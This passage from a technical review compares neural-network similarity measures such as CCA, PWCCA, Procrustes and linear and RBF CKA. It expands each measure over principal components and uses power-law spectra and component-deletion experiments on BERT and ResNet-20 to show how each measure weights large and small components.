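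The exponent also depends on the window of ranks used in the fit. For the CIFAR-10 images, it is 1.35 over ranks 11 to 200 and 1.29 over ranks 1 to 100. Least squares gives every rank equal weight, and most ranks crowd together at the right-hand end of a logarithmic axis. In a fit over ranks 10 to 999, nine tenths of the points lie above rank 100, so the exponent mainly describes components in the hundreds. Exponents from different windows are best not compared, which limits the usefulness of comparing rows in the last column of the table.

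Measuring a spectrum with a finite sample distorts its tail. Suppose a layer has 100,000 units and an exponent of exactly 1, and we measure it with 2,816 images, as Kong and colleagues did. After centering, the sample has at most 2,815 nonzero eigenvalues. About 30 percent of the true variance lies beyond that rank, and it gets added to the eigenvalues that remain. If it were spread evenly, it would more than double the eigenvalue at rank 999 but hardly change the one at rank 10, so the fitted line would be too flat. This may explain some of the gap between 1 and the exponents Kong and colleagues found in ResNets. Their comparison of robust with ordinary networks is more reliable, since both were measured with the same number of images.

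Sampling can also make a flat spectrum appear to slope. If a layer's units are independent and equally variable, its true spectrum is flat. But with twice as many inputs as units, the measured eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9 times their true value, and sorting them in descending order produces a decay.

Sampling does not cause all departures from a power law. Paquette and colleagues calculated the spectra of random layers exactly and found a flat floor at the end for some activation functions. The Heaviside function, which outputs 0 or 1, had a clear floor, while any floor for ReLU lay below the rest of the spectrum. They also found that when the input exponent is below 1, the spectrum of a random layer can break into steps. With a cubic activation, the components that depend linearly on the input come first, followed by a drop and then the components that depend on products of three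 coordinates. The theorem's single formula does not cover input exponents below 1, and many middle layers of trained convolutional networks have exponents in that range.

Ghosh and colleagues cite Martin and colleagues (2021), who found power laws in the eigenvalues of weight matrices and used their exponents to predict how well networks perform. These spectra don't show how activations vary, because a trained network's weights don't change from one input to the next. The exponents are also on a different scale, because work on weights usually reports the density of eigenvalues at each size, not eigenvalue size by rank. If $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$, that density falls as $\lambda^{-(1+1/\alpha)}$, so a rank exponent of 1 corresponds to a density exponent of 2.

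A straight line often fits the first few components worst. The ten class averages in CIFAR-10 networks are one example. Leaving out the centering step, as the formula that Ghosh and colleagues print does, can produce another, because the average activation then enters the spectrum as an extra component, often a large one. Paquette and colleagues prove that this can't change the exponent of the tail, because the extra component shifts the other eigenvalues by at most one place in the ranking. It can still change the top of the spectrum a great deal.

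In extreme cases, one or two directions hold nearly all the variance. This happened within a few thousand training steps when Jha and Reagen widened the feed-forward layers of a 250-million-parameter model that normalized its activations after each block instead of before. The model failed to train, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to more than 1,400. Normalizing the weights as well kept the spectrum spread out and brought perplexity down to about 25. However, some wide or deep networks that work well also have a single dominant component.

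An exponent fitted to the tail of the spectrum does not reflect changes in the largest eigenvalues. If a layer has 1,000 components and an exponent of 1, making the first eigenvalue ten times larger lowers the participation ratio from about 34 to 2.7 but leaves the slope over ranks 11 to 200 unchanged.

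## How each similarity measure weights the components

Making a layer's first eigenvalue ten times larger changes some similarity scores a lot and others not at all. The formulas for the measures operate on whole activation matrices, so this difference is easier to see when the formulas are expanded in principal components.

### CCA and CKA as sums of overlaps

Take the singular value decompositions $X=U_XS_XV_X^T$ and $Y=U_YS_YV_Y^T$. Write $u_i$ and $w_j$ for the columns of $U_X$ and $U_Y$ (the components' patterns over inputs, which are also eigenvectors of the Gram matrices), and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ for the two layers' eigenvalues. The overlap of two patterns is the square of their inner product,

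$$M_{ij}=(u_i^Tw_j)^2,$$

which is 1 if the patterns coincide (up to sign) and 0 if they are orthogonal. For networks A and B from the four-photograph example, $M_{11}=M_{22}=0$ and $M_{12}=M_{21}=1$, since the leading pattern of each network is the second pattern of the other.

The canonical correlations are the singular values of $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\Sigma_{XY}\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$. In terms of the decompositions,

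$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}=\sqrt n\,V_XS_X^{-1}V_X^T,\qquad \Sigma_{XY}=\tfrac1n V_XS_XU_X^TU_YS_YV_Y^T.$$

When we multiply the three factors, $S_X^{-1}$ cancels $S_X$, $S_Y$ cancels $S_Y^{-1}$, and $V_XU_X^TU_YV_Y^T$ remains. The outer factors are rotations and don't affect singular values, so the $\rho_i$ are the singular values of $U_X^TU_Y$. The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the squares of its entries, and therefore

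$$\frac1p\sum_i\rho_i^2=\frac1p\sum_{i,j}M_{ij},$$

with $p$ the number of components in the narrower layer. No eigenvalue appears anywhere. The sum of row $i$ of $M$ is the share of the pattern $u_i$ that a linear regression on $Y$ can predict, so mean squared CCA averages this share over components and counts the thousandth as much as the first. The plain mean of the $\rho_i$ doesn't reduce to a sum of overlaps, but it depends only on $U_X^TU_Y$ and is equally free of eigenvalues.

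For linear CKA, write each Gram matrix as a sum over components, $XX^T=n\sum_i\lambda_iu_iu_i^T$, and likewise for $Y$. The trace of $u_iu_i^Tw_jw_j^T$ is exactly $M_{ij}$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_jM_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

The factors of $n$ cancel. Kornblith and colleagues compared these two expressions in 2019 and pointed out that the same overlaps could be weighted in other ways. Both measures add up the same table of overlaps, but CKA first multiplies each entry by the product of the two corresponding eigenvalues. For A and B this gives $(9\cdot1+1\cdot9)/82$, the 0.22 found earlier. RSA with squared distances and a centering step is the same measure as CKA, so it has the same weights.

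If $Y$ is a copy of $X$ in which patterns $i$ and $k$ have exchanged variances, the numerator of the CKA expression falls by $(\lambda_i-\lambda_k)^2$. The drop is large when the eigenvalues are far apart, as in A and B, where it is 64 out of 82. In a layer with 1,000 components and an exponent of 1, exchanging components 1 and 2 lowers CKA to 0.85, while exchanging components 500 and 501 lowers it by less than a billionth. The tiny drop in the second case is reasonable because components with nearly equal variance have no stable order, and a slightly different set of inputs could reverse them. CCA doesn't change in any of these cases.

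### SVCCA, PWCCA and NBS

SVCCA discards all components beyond $k_X$ in one layer and $k_Y$ in the other. With squared correlations, this leaves

$$\frac{1}{\min(k_X,k_Y)}\sum_{i\le k_X}\sum_{j\le k_Y}M_{ij}.$$

Components above the cut get a weight of 1, and the rest get 0. The eigenvalues affect the score only through the position of the cut, which is a matter of convention. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025), for example, keeps the ten leading components of each layer, whatever share of the variance they hold.

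The choice of denominator is also a convention. *A Case Study of Low Ranked Self-Expressive Structures in Neural Network Representations* (Saini, Shiao and colleagues) derives a step-function version of CKA from subspace clustering, which expresses each input as a combination of other inputs. In its noiseless form, this version has the same numerator as the squared SVCCA score but divides by $\sqrt{k_Xk_Y}$. Suppose two layers share all 1,000 patterns in the same order, but one has an exponent of 1 and the other an exponent of 2. The paper's 80 percent threshold keeps 224 components of the flatter layer and 3 of the steeper one. SVCCA gives $3/3=1$, whereas the step-function CKA gives $3/\sqrt{672}$, or 0.12, because it also penalizes the difference in the number of components kept.

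The absolute values in PWCCA's weights prevent a tidy expansion. Kornblith and colleagues found one by squaring both the inner products and the correlations. The result is the share of variance in $X$ that a linear regression on $Y$ explains:

$$R^2=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_iM_{ij}}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

This measure weights each pattern in proportion to its variance in $X$. The pattern's variance in $Y$ has no effect as long as it is nonzero. The score for A and B is 1 because B contains both of A's patterns, even though A's largest pattern is B's smallest.

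NBS has no general expansion of this kind. Its numerator is the nuclear norm of a matrix whose entries are $n\sqrt{\lambda_i\mu_j}\,(u_i^Tw_j)$, and a nuclear norm is not a sum over entries. It becomes one when every pattern of $X$ either coincides with a pattern of $Y$ or is orthogonal to all of them. The matrix then has at most one nonzero entry in each row and column, its singular values are the sizes of those entries, and

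$$\mathrm{NBS}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{\lambda_i\mu_j}\,M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i\sum_j\mu_j}}.$$

A shared component with the same variance $\lambda_i$ in both layers has weight $\lambda_i$ in NBS and $\lambda_i^2$ in CKA. For A and B, the formula gives $(3+3)/10=0.6$.

When patterns overlap only partly, the right-hand side is a lower bound on NBS. Harvey and colleagues proved this in 2023, and also showed that the two sides are equal when the Gram matrices commute. For example, if two layers have one component each and an overlap of 0.5, CKA and the lower bound are both 0.5, but NBS is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. So part of the difference between NBS and CKA comes from how they treat partial overlaps, and would remain even if all of a layer's components had the same variance.

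The table collects the weights.

| Measure | Weight on the overlap $M_{ij}$ | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | $1$ | number of components in the narrower layer |
| SVCCA, squared correlations | $1$ if $i\le k_X$ and $j\le k_Y$, otherwise $0$ | $\min(k_X,k_Y)$ |
| Squared PWCCA (linear regression) | $\lambda_i$ | $\sum\lambda_i$ |
| NBS, if patterns match one to one | $\sqrt{\lambda_i\mu_j}$ | $\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i\sum\mu_j}$ |
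| Linear CKA | $\lambda_i\mu_j$ | $\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2\sum\mu_j^2}$ |

### A power-law example

Suppose two layers have 1,000 components each and an exponent of exactly 1, so that $\lambda_i=1/i$. They share their ten leading patterns, in the same order, and each remaining pattern is orthogonal to every pattern in the other layer. This is possible with at least 1,991 inputs. The overlaps are 1 for the ten matching pairs and 0 otherwise, so each score is the fraction of the relevant sum that the ten shared patterns contribute.

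The eigenvalues add up to 7.485, and the first ten contribute 2.929, or 39 percent, so the two layers score 0.39 on NBS. The squared eigenvalues add up to 1.644, and the first ten contribute 1.550, or 94 percent, so the layers score 0.94 on linear CKA. Mean squared CCA is 10/1,000, or 0.01. All three scores are correct for layers that agree on ten components out of a thousand.

The SVCCA score depends on how many components are kept from each layer. A threshold of 99 percent of the variance keeps 928, and the score is 10/928, or about 0.01. Keeping ten components per layer, as Kang and colleagues do, gives a score of 1.

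| Patterns in common | Exponent | Mean squared CCA | SVCCA at 99% | Squared PWCCA | NBS | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| First 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| First 10 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.9997 |
| First only | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| First only | 2 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
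| All except the first 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| All 1,000 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

At an exponent of 2, the 99 percent threshold keeps only 57 components, so the same ten shared patterns give an SVCCA score of 10/57 instead of 10/928. Differences in SVCCA scores between layers with different exponents therefore partly reflect the exponents.

When two layers have the same power-law spectrum, CKA at exponent $\alpha$ equals NBS at exponent $2\alpha$, because NBS weights component $i$ by $i^{-\alpha}$ and CKA weights it by the square, $i^{-2\alpha}$. As the number of components grows, the sum of the NBS weights diverges for exponents up to 1, while the sum of the CKA weights diverges only for exponents up to 0.5. For exponents between 0.5 and 1, the first ten components' share of the total weight therefore tends to zero in NBS, but not in CKA, as the layer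 gets wider.

How strongly CKA depends on the top of the spectrum varies with how fast the layer's spectrum decays. Saini and colleagues argue that under power-law decay, the first pair of patterns gets at least a third of CKA's total weight. They give this bound for any exponent of at least 1 on the squared eigenvalues, but it fails close to 1 because the sum of squared eigenvalues grows without limit. For a long spectrum, the bound requires an exponent of at least about 1.42, which corresponds to $\alpha$ of about 0.71 for the eigenvalues themselves. The first component's weight is 61 percent at $\alpha=1$ and 92 percent at $\alpha=2$. Paquette and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.33 to the flattest layer of a trained ResNet-20. An exact power law with that exponent and 1,000 components would give the first component under 4 percent of the weight and the first ten together about 15 percent.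 Real layers often have a few leading components well above the fitted line, which raises these figures.

In the sixth row of the table, the layers share 990 patterns and lack only the ten largest. Mean squared CCA is 0.99 and linear CKA is 0.06. Kornblith and colleagues made a related complaint about CCA, that two layers that match only in their large components get the same score as two that match only in their small ones. If our two layers shared only the 500 largest patterns or only the 500 smallest, mean squared CCA would be 0.5 in both cases, while CKA would be 0.999 for the largest and 0.0006 for the smallest.

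In the last row, the two representations share all their patterns, but their spectra have different exponents. CKA and NBS both fall below 1, and NBS falls further because it gives more weight to the tails, where the relative difference between the spectra is largest. A low NBS score can therefore result from different patterns or from the same patterns with different relative variances.

Knowing one score says little about the other. The 2023 paper by Harvey and colleagues proves bounds that depend on rank, the number of components with any variance:

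$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{r_Xr_Y}}\le\mathrm{NBS}^2\le\min(r_X,r_Y)\,\mathrm{CKA}.$$

With 1,000 components per layer, a CKA of 0.94 guarantees only that NBS lies between 0.03 and 1. The participation ratio can replace the rank in the lower bound, because the proof of that bound doesn't need the step that introduces the rank. For an exponent of 1, the participation ratio is about 34, which raises the lower bound to 0.17, still far below 0.94. Harvey and colleagues found CKA and NBS scores that differed by a factor of two or three in random pairs of matrices.

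### Replacing a component and deleting it

A direct way to measure how much a score depends on component $k$ is to alter only that component. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) do this in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* by replacing $u_k$ with a random pattern scaled to keep the variance the same. They leave the eigenvalues, the directions in activation space and all the other patterns unchanged, then compare the altered layer with the original.

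A random pattern is nearly orthogonal to any given pattern when there are many inputs, with an average overlap of $1/(n-1)$. If we treat these overlaps as zero, the overlap table has 1s along its diagonal except in position $k$, and the eigenvector forms give

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

The loss grows with the square of the component's variance in CKA and linearly with the variance in NBS. Cloos and colleagues report that both formulas closely fit recordings from monkeys.

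They also analyze the angular Procrustes distance, rescaled to a score of $1-\tfrac2\pi\arccos(\mathrm{NBS})$. For a small loss $\varepsilon$, $\arccos(1-\varepsilon)$ is about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so replacing a minor component lowers the angular score in proportion to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, the component's singular value. Taking the arccosine of CKA likewise changes its dependence on $\lambda_k^2$ to a dependence on $\lambda_k$. Because the arccosine is monotonic, it can't change which of two damaged layers ranks as closer to the original, but it stretches the top of the scale, which makes small losses easier to see.

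Deleting a component sets its variance to zero and puts nothing in its place. Suppose $R$ is the set of components that remain. The overlap of each remaining pattern with itself is 1, so CKA between the original and the reduced layer is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in R}\lambda_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i\in R}\lambda_i^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\in R}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}.$$

When components are deleted, the NBS score is the square root of the retained share of the variance. The numerator is the same as after replacement, but the denominator is smaller because the reduced layer is smaller. Deletion projects the Gram matrix, treated as a vector, onto the part that survives. The cosine between a vector and its projection is the ratio of their lengths, which here is the square root of the retained share. After replacement, the vector is as long as the original but points partly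 in a direction that adds nothing to the cosine, so the cosine is the retained share itself.

The table applies these formulas to single components in a layer with 1,000 components and an exponent of 1.

| Component | Replace: CKA | Replace: NBS | Replace: angular Procrustes score | Delete: CKA | Delete: NBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.866 | 0.67 | 0.626 | 0.931 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.987 | 0.90 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
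| 100 | 0.99994 | 0.9987 | 0.97 | 0.99997 | 0.9993 |

Deleting a minor component lowers the score about half as much as replacing it, because $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ is close to $1-\varepsilon/2$. The gap between the two scores is larger when many components are lost. Deleting all but the first ten components gives a CKA of 0.97 and an NBS of 0.63. Replacing the other 990 with patterns that match nothing in the original gives 0.94 and 0.39, as in the worked example. Scores from deletion and replacement experiments are therefore not interchangeable, even when the same components are lost.

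CCA can't detect the deletion of components. It averages over the directions of the narrower layer, which here is the reduced one, and the original layer contains all of those directions, so the score is 1. Computing this score requires dropping the empty directions first, because the reduced layer's covariance matrix has no inverse. Whether the squared version of PWCCA detects the deletion depends on the order of the two layers. With ten components left, the reduced layer explains 39 percent of the variance in the original, while the original explains all of the variance in the reduced layer.

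### From CCA to CKA by degrees

Equal weights and products of eigenvalues are two ends of a continuous range. Canonical ridge, a regularized form of CCA that dates from 1976, adds a penalty $\kappa$ on large coefficients in the weighted sums of units. Kornblith and colleagues show that each overlap then gets the weight

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\cdot\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\kappa}.$$

With no penalty ($\kappa=0$), all weights are 1, which gives CCA. When $\kappa$ is much larger than every eigenvalue, the weights approach $\lambda_i\mu_j/\kappa^2$, and normalizing the score cancels the constant and gives linear CKA. An intermediate penalty acts as a softened version of SVCCA's cutoff. Components with variance well above $\kappa$ have nearly full weight, and those well below it have weight roughly proportional to their variance. A heavy penalty on one layer and none on the other gives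 linear regression, again with suitable normalization.

In the worked example with ten shared patterns and an exponent of 1, setting $\kappa$ equal to the first eigenvalue gives a score of 0.87. Setting it to the tenth gives 0.49, and to the hundredth 0.10. Changing $\kappa$ alone thus moves the score across most of the range between CKA's 0.94 and CCA's 0.01. Kornblith and colleagues decided against using this measure for exploratory work because the user would have to choose $\kappa$. Cross-validation could choose it, but that takes a lot of computation, the result would depend on the sample size, and the procedure would optimize the mapping between layers, which they did not want to measure.

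Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, arrive at the same family from a different question: if we train a linear readout on each layer for the same task, how similar are the two outputs? A task here is a list $z$ of one target number per input. The readout weights $v$ maximize agreement with the target minus a cost,

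$$\frac1n z^TXv-\frac12v^T(aC+bI)v,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix, $a$ sets the price of a large output and $b$ the price of large weights. The best readout multiplies the part of $z$ along pattern $u_i$ by $\lambda_i/(a\lambda_i+b)$. Averaged over random tasks whose targets are uncorrelated from input to input, the inner product of the two networks' outputs is the sum of overlaps with these factors as weights.

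Normalizing that average gives mean squared CCA when $b=0$ and linear CKA when $a=0$. A readout needs large weights to extract a strong signal from a component with little variance. When $a=0$, the penalty is on large weights, so the readout makes little use of such components and CKA gives them correspondingly little weight. When $b=0$, the penalty is only on the size of the output, so the readout can use a low-variance component as easily as a high-variance one. When both penalties are above zero, the factors are those of ridge regression. They also appear in GULP, a distance between representations that the paper places in the same family.

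The effective number of shared dimensions, which the paper credits to Giaffar and colleagues, belongs to the same family. It has CKA's weights but a different normalization, so that a layer compared with itself scores its participation ratio. It equals CKA times $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\mathrm{PR}_Y}$. For the two layers that share exactly ten patterns, it is $0.94\times34$, or about 32. The score is close to 34 because the layers share the patterns with the most variance, and it isn't a count of the shared patterns.

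### What an RBF kernel changes

All the CKA results so far use inner products. The usual alternative is the Gaussian or RBF (radial basis function) kernel, which turns the distance between a layer's responses to two inputs into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2d^2}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the median distance between responses, so the bandwidth $\sigma$ is a multiple of it. Kornblith and colleagues used multiples of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Williams (2025) notes that the implied distance between two inputs rises with the original distance and then saturates, and the bandwidth sets how quickly.

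An RBF kernel doesn't give extra weight to the lower components. The squared distance between inputs $a$ and $b$ is

$$\|x_a-x_b\|^2=n\sum_i\lambda_i\,(u_{ia}-u_{ib})^2,$$

so every component enters in proportion to its variance before the exponential applies. What the bandwidth changes is how much large distances count relative to small ones. A narrow kernel compares which inputs are close neighbors, and a wide one compares the whole arrangement.

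In *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, Alvarez proves that RBF CKA converges to linear CKA as the bandwidth grows. At large bandwidths, the exponential is close to 1 minus a multiple of the squared distance. Centering removes the 1, and centered squared distances are equivalent to inner products, as in RSA. The result fails without centering. Alvarez gives an example with two inputs and two units in which uncentered linear alignment is $3/\sqrt{14}$, about 0.80, while the uncentered Gaussian version is 1 at every bandwidth.

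The difference between RBF and linear CKA is at most a constant times $(\rho/\sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth and $\rho$ is the largest distance between responses divided by the median distance. Alvarez calls $\rho$ the eccentricity and recommends bandwidths below it for nonlinear comparisons. Even at those bandwidths, the two measures may not differ visibly, as with networks A and B, whose eccentricity is 1.05.

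| Bandwidth (multiple of median distance) | RBF CKA for A and B |
|---|---|
| very large (linear CKA) | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 |

RBF CKA rises to 0.91 at a bandwidth of 0.2 because, in both networks, each photograph is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. Two responses at the median distance have a similarity of about four in a million, and even the closest pairs reach only 0.25. The rise is therefore not evidence that A and B have more in common at close range. As the bandwidth shrinks further, every Gram matrix approaches the identity matrix, and RBF CKA approaches 1 for any two layers in which no two inputs produce the same response.

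Alvarez expects $\rho$ to be close to 1 in high-dimensional layers, because distances between random points in many dimensions are all nearly equal. How much the distances vary depends on the spectrum, not on the number of units. For Gaussian activations, the standard deviation of the squared distance, divided by its mean, is $\sqrt{2/\mathrm{PR}}$. With 1,000 components, this ratio is 24 percent at an exponent of 1 and 89 percent at an exponent of 2. Distances therefore vary widely in a layer with a steep spectrum, even if it has many units, and RBF CKA can differ from linear CKA over a wider range of bandwidths.

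The sum over overlaps still holds for an RBF kernel if we use the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the kernel's own centered Gram matrix. At moderate bandwidths, these eigenvectors include patterns that the linear version lacks. For A and B, a third pattern appears that separates dogs by day and trucks at night from the other two photographs. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) proves that the kernel's eigenvalues and components converge to those of ordinary PCA as the bandwidth grows, again with an error of order $(\rho/\sigma)^2$. In the experiments, eccentricity predicted well how fast the top principal directions converged. The lower components should need larger bandwidths, because the same error is larger relative to a smaller eigenvalue.

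## Experiments that delete or replace components

The deletion formula gives the fall in a CKA or NBS score for any spectrum, but not whether the fall is as large as it should be. A drop from 1 to 0.99 is too small if the deleted components carried something important, but appropriate if they carried only noise. An experiment therefore needs a way to measure what the layer lost that doesn't depend on the similarity score.

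In the usual design, the experimenter deletes some principal components from one layer's activation matrix, then measures the similarity between the original and reduced layers and how much accuracy a linear probe loses when it uses only the reduced layer. The experimenter repeats these measurements as more components are deleted. A good similarity measure should show a clear difference between the two layers by the time the probe has lost much of its accuracy.

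Ding and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 and described it with two terms from statistics. A measure has sensitivity if it responds to changes that alter what a representation can do, and specificity if it stays the same when a change has no such effect.

### BERT's last layer

The main example was BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 units. Components were deleted from its last layer, smallest first, and probes were trained to classify sentences as positive or negative in sentiment. With all the components in place, the probe was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

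A threshold for a "clear difference" is hard to choose because a score of 0.95 means different things in CKA and Procrustes. Ding and colleagues used the distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds as the threshold, computing it separately for each measure. Such models make very similar predictions on ordinary data, so if a deletion changed the score less than a new seed does, its effect would be hard to tell from noise.

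| Measure | Components deleted when the distance passes the seed baseline | Components left, of 768 | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 345 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

By the time the CKA distance passed its baseline, the probe had lost 17 of the 30 percentage points by which it beat guessing.

The deletions are less drastic than the percentages make them sound. In a layer with 768 components and an exponent of 1, the smallest 97 percent hold a little under half of the variance. After their deletion, the formula gives a CKA of 0.987 and an NBS of 0.72.

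PWCCA outperforms Procrustes partly because it weights each pattern by a sum of absolute inner products. For a pattern spread over many units, this weight is roughly proportional to the pattern's singular value. The squared version weights each pattern by its variance, so low-variance patterns count for more in PWCCA. Both versions detect a deletion only if the weights come from the full layer. Plain mean CCA responds to deletion because Ding and colleagues divide the sum of correlations by the number of units in the first layer. If the full layer comes first, the distance is the fraction of components deleted.

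### How much depends on the baseline

Each measure has its own seed baseline, so a measure can pass the test early either because it responds strongly to deletion or because it rates networks with different seeds as very similar. The table can't separate these two explanations, but algebra can show how much the choice of threshold matters. The next table gives both measures the same threshold, using the same idealized layer with 768 components and an exponent of 1.

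| Threshold | Deleted before linear CKA falls below it | Deleted before NBS falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 96% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 99.7% | 75% |

Under either threshold, CKA detects the change only after nearly all the components are deleted. For NBS, and so for Procrustes, the result ranges from 13 to 75 percent. The finding that CKA responds late is therefore fairly robust, but the 85 percent figure for Procrustes depends heavily on the distance between two BERT models trained from different seeds.

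PWCCA can be so sensitive to the random seed that it fails to match corresponding layers in two networks. Ding and colleagues compared every layer with every other layer, within and across networks, in five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network. By CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than either was to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own network. Procrustes could make the same distinction only for layers four or five steps apart. Kornblith and colleagues had already reported that CKA, unlike CCA, matches corresponding layers across seeds.

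Ding and colleagues suggest that the layer result may arise because random initialization adds noise, particularly to the minor components, while layers of the same network preserve those components more easily. A measure that gives the minor components a lot of weight will then score neighboring layers as very similar and separate networks as very different. The same weighting makes a measure more sensitive to deletions, so it may well explain both PWCCA's success in one test and its failure in the other.

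### Ranking 140 versions of one layer

Ding and colleagues replaced the threshold with a more quantitative test of whether larger distances go with larger differences in function. They built sets of representations and, in each set, took the one with the highest probe accuracy as the reference. For every other representation, they measured its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy. They then reported the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences, which is 1 if both put the representations in the same order.

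The deletion test uses 140 representations from ten BERT models with different seeds, each at 14 levels of deletion, from all 768 components kept down to one. Multiple seeds are essential because CKA and NBS both fall with every further deletion within a single network. They would therefore rank its 14 versions identically and get the same rank correlation. The measures can differ only in how they rank a deletion in one network against a change of seed. Like the threshold test, this test compares the effect of deletion with the effect of the seed, and neither test measures sensitivity to deletion alone.

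The companion set for layer depth has 120 members, one for each of the 12 layers in each of the same ten models. Its probes classify sentiment or predict whether a sentence answers a given question.

| Representations | Probe | PWCCA | Procrustes | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and deletion, mean of layers 8–12 | sentiment | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| Seeds and deletion, last layer | sentiment | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.766 |
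| Seeds and depth | sentiment | 0.829 | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| Seeds and depth | question answering | 0.763 | 0.862 | 0.876 |

PWCCA performs best when the representations differ in how many components were deleted, and CKA performs best when they differ in depth. Procrustes comes close to the best measure in both cases, which is why Ding and colleagues recommend it. If anything, the choice of deletion levels favored CKA, because half of the 14 levels leave 118 components or fewer, the range where CKA changes most.

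The evidence for Procrustes is weaker across a wider range of tests. Its rank correlation averaged 0.580 over all of Ding and colleagues' language benchmarks, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) ranks measures across many published tests of this kind and finds that none generally stands out, though most of those tests compared only a few measures.

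Another benchmark casts doubt on the seed baseline. It uses 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies perform alike on ordinary test data, but their accuracy ranges from 0 to nearly 60 percent on sentence pairs designed so that judging by word overlap fails. Distances between the copies' representations, computed on ordinary data, tracked these accuracy differences moderately well, with mean rank correlations of 0.568 for PWCCA, 0.551 for Procrustes and 0.462 for CKA. In the last layer, the correlation was only 0.192 for CKA but 0.574 for PWCCA.

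A change of seed can therefore alter what a network does, so part of the distance between seeds reflects a real difference in function. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this about their layer-by-layer comparison, which counted all sensitivity to the seed as a defect, whereas this benchmark rewards some of it. The same caution applies to the deletion threshold, because a large distance between seeds does not prove that a measure has poor specificity. No measure did well when the pretraining seed also varied. Mean rank correlations stayed below 0.25 on both of their stress tests, and *GULP* (2022), which reran them, found significant correlations only for its own distance at stronger regularization.

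### Flatter weights on ResNet-20

If CKA responds late because it squares the eigenvalues, weighting the components more evenly should make it respond earlier. Saini and colleagues tested this with LRSC-CKA, their step-function version of CKA, named after low-rank subspace clustering. It keeps enough components to reach 80 percent of the variance and, in its noiseless form, weights them equally.

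Their experiments used a noise-robust form whose weights are not quite equal. In place of the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, component $i$ gets

$$1-\frac{\lambda_c}{\lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_c$ is the variance at the cutoff. With an exponent of 1 and a cutoff at rank $c$, this is $1-i/c$, a straight line from nearly 1 down to 0. That is still much flatter than linear CKA, which uses $1/i$.

Saini and colleagues trained five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and tested the last five layers of each. One test started with only the first component and added more until the layer had half of them. The other started with the largest 80 percent of the components and deleted the smallest until 30 percent remained. At every step they compared the reduced layer with the original, then correlated the similarity scores with the losses in probe accuracy. Similarity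 should fall as the loss grows, so the ideal correlation is −1. The ranges below cover the five networks, with each network's correlations averaged over its five layers.

| Test | Dataset | Linear CKA | LRSC-CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding from the top | CIFAR-10 | −0.95 to −0.97 | −0.88 to −0.90 |
| Adding from the top | CIFAR-100 | −0.84 to −0.85 | −0.98 to −0.99 |
| Deleting from the bottom | CIFAR-10 | −0.44 to −0.62 | −0.93 to −0.95 |
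| Deleting from the bottom | CIFAR-100 | −0.53 to −0.57 | −0.94 to −0.96 |

Both measures do well near the top of the spectrum, and LRSC-CKA does much better at the bottom. The averages for linear CKA at the bottom don't describe a typical layer, because the standard deviations are 0.45 to 0.80, compared with at most 0.03 for LRSC-CKA. A correlation can't go below −1, so a mean near −0.5 with a standard deviation near 0.75 means some layers had a strongly positive correlation. For example, four layers at −0.9 and one at +1 would give a mean of −0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.76.

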